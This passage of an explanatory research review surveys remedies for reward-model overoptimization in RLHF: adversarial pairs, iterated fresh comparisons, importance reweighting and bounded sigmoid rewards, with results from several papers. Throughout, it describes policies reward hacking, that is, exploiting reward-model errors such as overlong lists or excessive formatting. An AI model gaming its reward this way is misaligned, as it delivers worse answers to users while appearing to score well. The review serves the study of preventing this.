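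With the resulting reward models, Bukharin and colleagues could train policies for up to three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The policies' best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was more room for error in deciding when to stop training. The average RewardBench score also barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, as one would expect if the corrected errors were in scoring responses that ordinary test pairs don't contain.

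No annotator labels the added pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if one model scores it high and the other scores it very low. To check this assumption, Bukharin and colleagues ran the search on three large public reward models and asked people to judge about 50 pairs for each. People judged the high-scoring response to be worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs. The assumption therefore usually holds, but some of the added pairs probably have wrong labels.

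The searches found different weaknesses in each of the three models, and responses that exposed a weakness in one model rarely exposed one in another, so developers need to repeat the search for each reward model they train. For an 8-billion-parameter model, two rounds raised total computation from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

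Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can't find errors that both reward models make. If both gave the answer with 40 list items a high score, the filter would discard it because the two scores agreed.

They also looked for bad responses by training a policy against an ordinary reward model for three times the optimal length. Only about 8% of its responses scored higher than the alternative but had lower gold quality, and the policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The run lasted only 150 steps, but it suggests that ordinary training can go somewhat too far without reaching the worst errors that a deliberate search finds.

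Bukharin and colleagues tested a baseline that needs less compute. It adds pairs in which the rejected response was written for a different prompt. These labels also require no human annotation and are almost always right. The method worked quite well, though training was less stable than with adversarial pairs. Training on off-topic responses helps the reward model score irrelevant answers lower, but it doesn't target the responses that the model overrates.

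### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's new responses. In iterated RLHF, developers optimize a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and small reward models. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator.

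After the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, and eventually dropped below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, but pooling also gives the reward model four times as much data, so this result alone doesn't show that the source of the comparisons mattered.

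The version that trained only on the latest round had as many comparisons as the first reward model, but they came from an optimized policy instead of the original policy. The collapse disappeared in this version too. This supports the diagnosis better than any result with ensembles, because only the kind of response had changed.

Fresh comparisons don't remove the problem permanently. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores during training. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy was producing responses unlike those in the new data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

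The policy that each round starts from also matters, and restarting from the original was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves reinforcement learning with few distinct responses to choose between. Low variety also makes the preference pairs less informative, since a choice between two nearly identical responses reveals little about what people prefer. Starting partway between the original and latest policies gave steady improvement, but the runs that had gone most wrong didn't recover.

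The experiment's models were tiny by current standards. Its gold evaluator gave labels without noise, while human annotators would be slower and less consistent. The first reward model learned from only about 1,000 comparisons, so it was probably poor even on responses like its training data.

Choosing pairs better might reduce the number of comparisons needed. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the same policy, so features that all its responses shared still canceled out. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. In the list example, that means comparing answers that have 40 list items with equally good answers that have none. Under the rising curve, the long list almost always wins. Under the flat curve it wins 70% of the time, and under the falling curve it almost never wins. If people chose the answer without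 a list in all ten of ten comparisons, the probability of that result under the flat curve would be about 6 in a million. Ten such comparisons could therefore distinguish between the curves, even though a million pairs with short lists would not.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Developers could also retrain the reward model for the new policy without collecting any labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weighting to the original preference pairs. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' density ratios:

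$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the winner and y_l the loser.

Weighting the training pairs can help when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose the value of a list rises up to three items and then falls, and the training data include a few pairs with five or six items. A straight line can't fit both the rise and the fall, and since most pairs have short lists, it will slope upward. If the policy writes lists of five or six items, giving more weight to the pairs with lists of that length makes the line fit that part of the curve instead. But if no training pair has more than three items, no choice of weights can reveal the decline.

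The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. Even best-of-16 can make each response in a pair 16 times as likely, which gives the pair a weight of 16², or 256. Keeping the bound's sampling error the same would take 256², or about 65,000, times as many comparisons. Reinforcement learning can produce far larger weights.

In their language-model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which makes them nearly equal. A pair that is a billion times more likely under the new policy counts at most about 2% more than one whose probability hasn't changed.

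The method still produced better policies. In Reddit summarization, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after two rounds of reward-model retraining, according to the gold evaluator. Ackermann and colleagues found a similar gain when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 to 4 percentage points.

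The weights probably did not cause most of this improvement. After each stage, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate test with one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Stronger weighting, with powers up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement. Retraining may also help regardless of the weighting, because a new reward model makes slightly different errors and the policy can no longer exploit the old ones.

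The clearest evidence for weighting comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. When Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights, the policy came close to the best possible reward after three stages, while ordinary training stalled. Weighting should work in this setting because such a small network can't fit the whole reward function, and the original samples overlap with the region where the policy moves next.

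*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related approach that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. The paper reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation dataset. Like reweighting, the approach uses information about which responses the policy now writes, not about whether people like them.

### Bounded scores

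Developers can leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before training the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several transformations and recommend

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the response's score and r_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt from the reference policy. The result is the probability, according to the Bradley–Terry model, that people would prefer the new response to the reference one. It always lies between 0 and 1, and the subtraction removes the free constant in each prompt's scores. The reward rises fastest when the two responses are about equally good, which is where training begins, and levels off as the new response pulls ahead.

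In the list example, suppose the reference response scores 1, the best response without a list scores 2, and the worst response with 40 items scores 11.3. The transformed rewards for the last two are 0.73 and 0.99997, so the bad response is still ahead, but by 0.27 instead of 9.3. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the original gap multiplies the odds of the bad response over the good one by about 10⁴⁰, and the transformed gap by only 15. If the reference policy almost never writes 40-item lists, a factor of 15 does little harm.

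A cap therefore limits the size of an error but doesn't change which response scores higher, so best-of-n picks the same response before and after the transformation. A weak KL penalty also undoes much of the cap's protection. At β = 0.01, the transformed gap still multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by nearly 500 billion.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one pass through the data, then used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to compare it with the supervised fine-tuned model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, where 50% means no change.

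| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference response | 70.8% |

The clipped version failed completely, and its responses were more than three times as long as the original model's. The limits depended on recent scores. As the policy found higher scores, the mean rose and the upper limit presumably rose with it, so the failure may not contradict the case for a fixed cap. A fixed cap reduced reward hacking in a separate experiment.

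Part of the sigmoid's benefit may come from stabilizing training rather than from how it affects scores for unfamiliar responses. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy will get, and very large rewards make those predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. They take this as evidence that a more stable critic is an important reason for the improvement. The near-zero win rates with the original score may therefore result from unstable training as well as errors in the reward model.

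The sigmoid also weakens the training signal among high-scoring responses. Two responses that score 5 and 6 points above the reference get rewards that differ by only 0.004. This slows learning at high scores, as Razin and colleagues' analysis of reward variance would predict, but it also slows the policy before it moves far into poorly covered regions. Fu and colleagues recommend stopping training when the reward levels off, and the sigmoid lengthens the period in which a developer can safely stop.

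### Costs and remaining gaps

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | What remains unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | A penalty for poor coverage | Hard to compute for networks, and passes over good unfamiliar responses | Differences that the features miss |
| Ensembles | Several extrapolations from the same data | Training and running about five reward models | Errors that all members share |
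| Adversarial training | About 1,000 pairs per round, with assumed labels | About three times the computation | Errors that both reward models share |
| Fresh comparisons | New judgments of the policy's responses | Labeling and retraining in every round | Responses beyond the latest round |
| Reweighting | More emphasis on the most relevant old pairs | Retraining, and knowing each response's probability under the original policy | Kinds of response missing from the old pairs |
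| Bounded scores | A limit on differences in reward | A weaker signal among good responses | The order of the responses |

The experiments used different policies, datasets and judges, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. Only fresh comparisons can add people's judgments of what the policy now writes, but in the experiment a gold evaluator made these comparisons instead of people. Adversarial training also adds labels, but infers them from disagreement between models.

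Some remedies work better together because they act on different parts of the process. Coste and colleagues needed both an ensemble and a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization under PPO. Wolf and colleagues combined ensembles with new comparisons by keeping the reward model from every round and using the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, this ensemble did clearly worse than one model trained on all the comparisons, but with 160-million-parameter models it came close by the fourth round. Its members were trained on responses from different policies, so they were less likely to share errors than five models trained on identical data.
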